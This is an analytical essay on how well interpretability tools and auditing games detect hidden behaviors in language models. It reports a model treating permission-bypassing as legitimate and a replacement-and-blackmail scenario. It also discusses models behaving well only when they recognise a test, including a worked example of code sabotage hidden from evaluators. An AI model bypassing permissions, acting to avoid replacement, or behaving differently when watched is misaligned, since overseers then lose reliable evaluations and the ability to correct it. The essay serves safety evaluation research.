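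Developers already use these tools on the harder cases. In its system cards, Anthropic has claimed, for example, that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. In a post about their research, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should for now count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

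The two kinds of case may be too different for the proxy argument to hold. Every CHIVE claim is about a part of the prompt that someone can edit, so a careful reader starts with much of the relevant evidence. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers argues that reading activations is most promising where little can be learned from inputs and outputs. Suppose a model concludes, without writing it down, that a scenario is a test, and therefore refrains from seriously harming someone. The obvious way to check is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse. But it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone, and a more convincing version would probably differ in other ways too.

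The failure on CHIVE is therefore evidence against the tools, but it doesn't settle whether they can detect unspoken beliefs. Success wouldn't have settled this either, because a tool could be good at identifying which words in a prompt mattered and still miss a suspicion that no word in the prompt expresses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied more directly whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. However, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These autoencoders also produce false details, so the output alone did not establish what the model believed.

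Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they checked their measure of test awareness in three ways. They compared tests with real use, rewrote scenarios to be more realistic, and altered activations to change the model's awareness of being tested. The measure moved in the predicted direction each time, which is good evidence that it tracks something related to being tested. But a safety evaluator needs to know whether Opus refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, and these results don't establish that.

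### Models that behave differently when tested

Test awareness also makes the scores less reliable, since a rule that fits every probe may still be wrong about ordinary use. For example, a model that writes secure code only when it recognizes a test might say that it always writes secure code because insecure code could harm users. An observer who believed this would correctly predict the model's behavior on every probe.

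Suppose a model adds security flaws to 1 percent of its code in ordinary use but never when it recognizes a test. If it never recognizes tests, 300 probes give an investigator a 95 percent chance of seeing a flaw. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, the investigator needs about 30,000 probes for the same chance, and if it recognizes all of them, no number is enough. The 30,000 figure also assumes that the unrecognized probes are typical, but they may be the ones that give the model little opportunity to do harm.

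Using real requests as probes gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. CHIVE partly does this by starting from WildChat, although an awkward edit may make a prompt look artificial. A developer can also compare a rule's predictions with records of actual use, where users permit it. If the rule is much less accurate on those records than on the probes, the model may be behaving differently when tested. This comparison works best for common behaviors, because few real conversations give a model the chance to do something catastrophic.

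Another option is to discard probes on which an activation-reading tool detects that the model is aware of being tested. The remaining probes would be only as trustworthy as the tool. Even if the tool were perfect, the investigator might have few high-stakes probes left.

### Ranking, suggesting and certifying

Researchers who only want to rank explanation methods need the order of the scores to hold in real use, but not the scores themselves. Comparing the methods on the same claims with the same observer is a reasonable start. But the order may depend on how researchers implanted the behaviors, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in several ways. Adding natural behaviors, as in CHIVE, would make a ranking more convincing. Even the best method may not be good enough to rely on, since 42 percent of runs with the best tool in AuditBench were unsuccessful.

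A method can be less accurate when it is used to suggest hypotheses, because someone will test each suggestion before acting on it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a native speaker of the other language. Anthropic's researchers used this clue to find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

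The tool deserves full credit only if the investigators wouldn't have had the idea without it. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes. For every behavior, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

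Bad suggestions can also make an investigation less likely to succeed. In AuditBench, one tool altered the target models' activations to make the models more honest, but this often produced false admissions of faults. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

Certifying that a behavior is absent is much harder, because the investigator has to know how often the search would miss it. Auditing games can help estimate that rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful behavior, and an auditor who finds such behaviors 58 percent of the time finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. With a detection rate of 22 percent, the average across tools for the hardest group of AuditBench models, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

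Even these figures may be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues told the investigator that every target model had an implanted behavior, and they did not penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. Their results therefore don't show how often an auditor would correctly report that a model has no such behavior. They also don't show how often it would find a behavior that arose naturally, or one in a model that is better at hiding it. Repeating the audit would help only if different runs missed different behaviors.

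Simulatability scores can't rule out hidden behavior either, because they are averages and can miss behavior that appears only on a rare trigger. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, even leading models' explanations sometimes misled every observer. A developer who reports that a search found nothing should therefore also report how often the same search found comparable implanted behaviors. If the model may recognize tests, the comparison should include models trained to behave well only when they detect a test.
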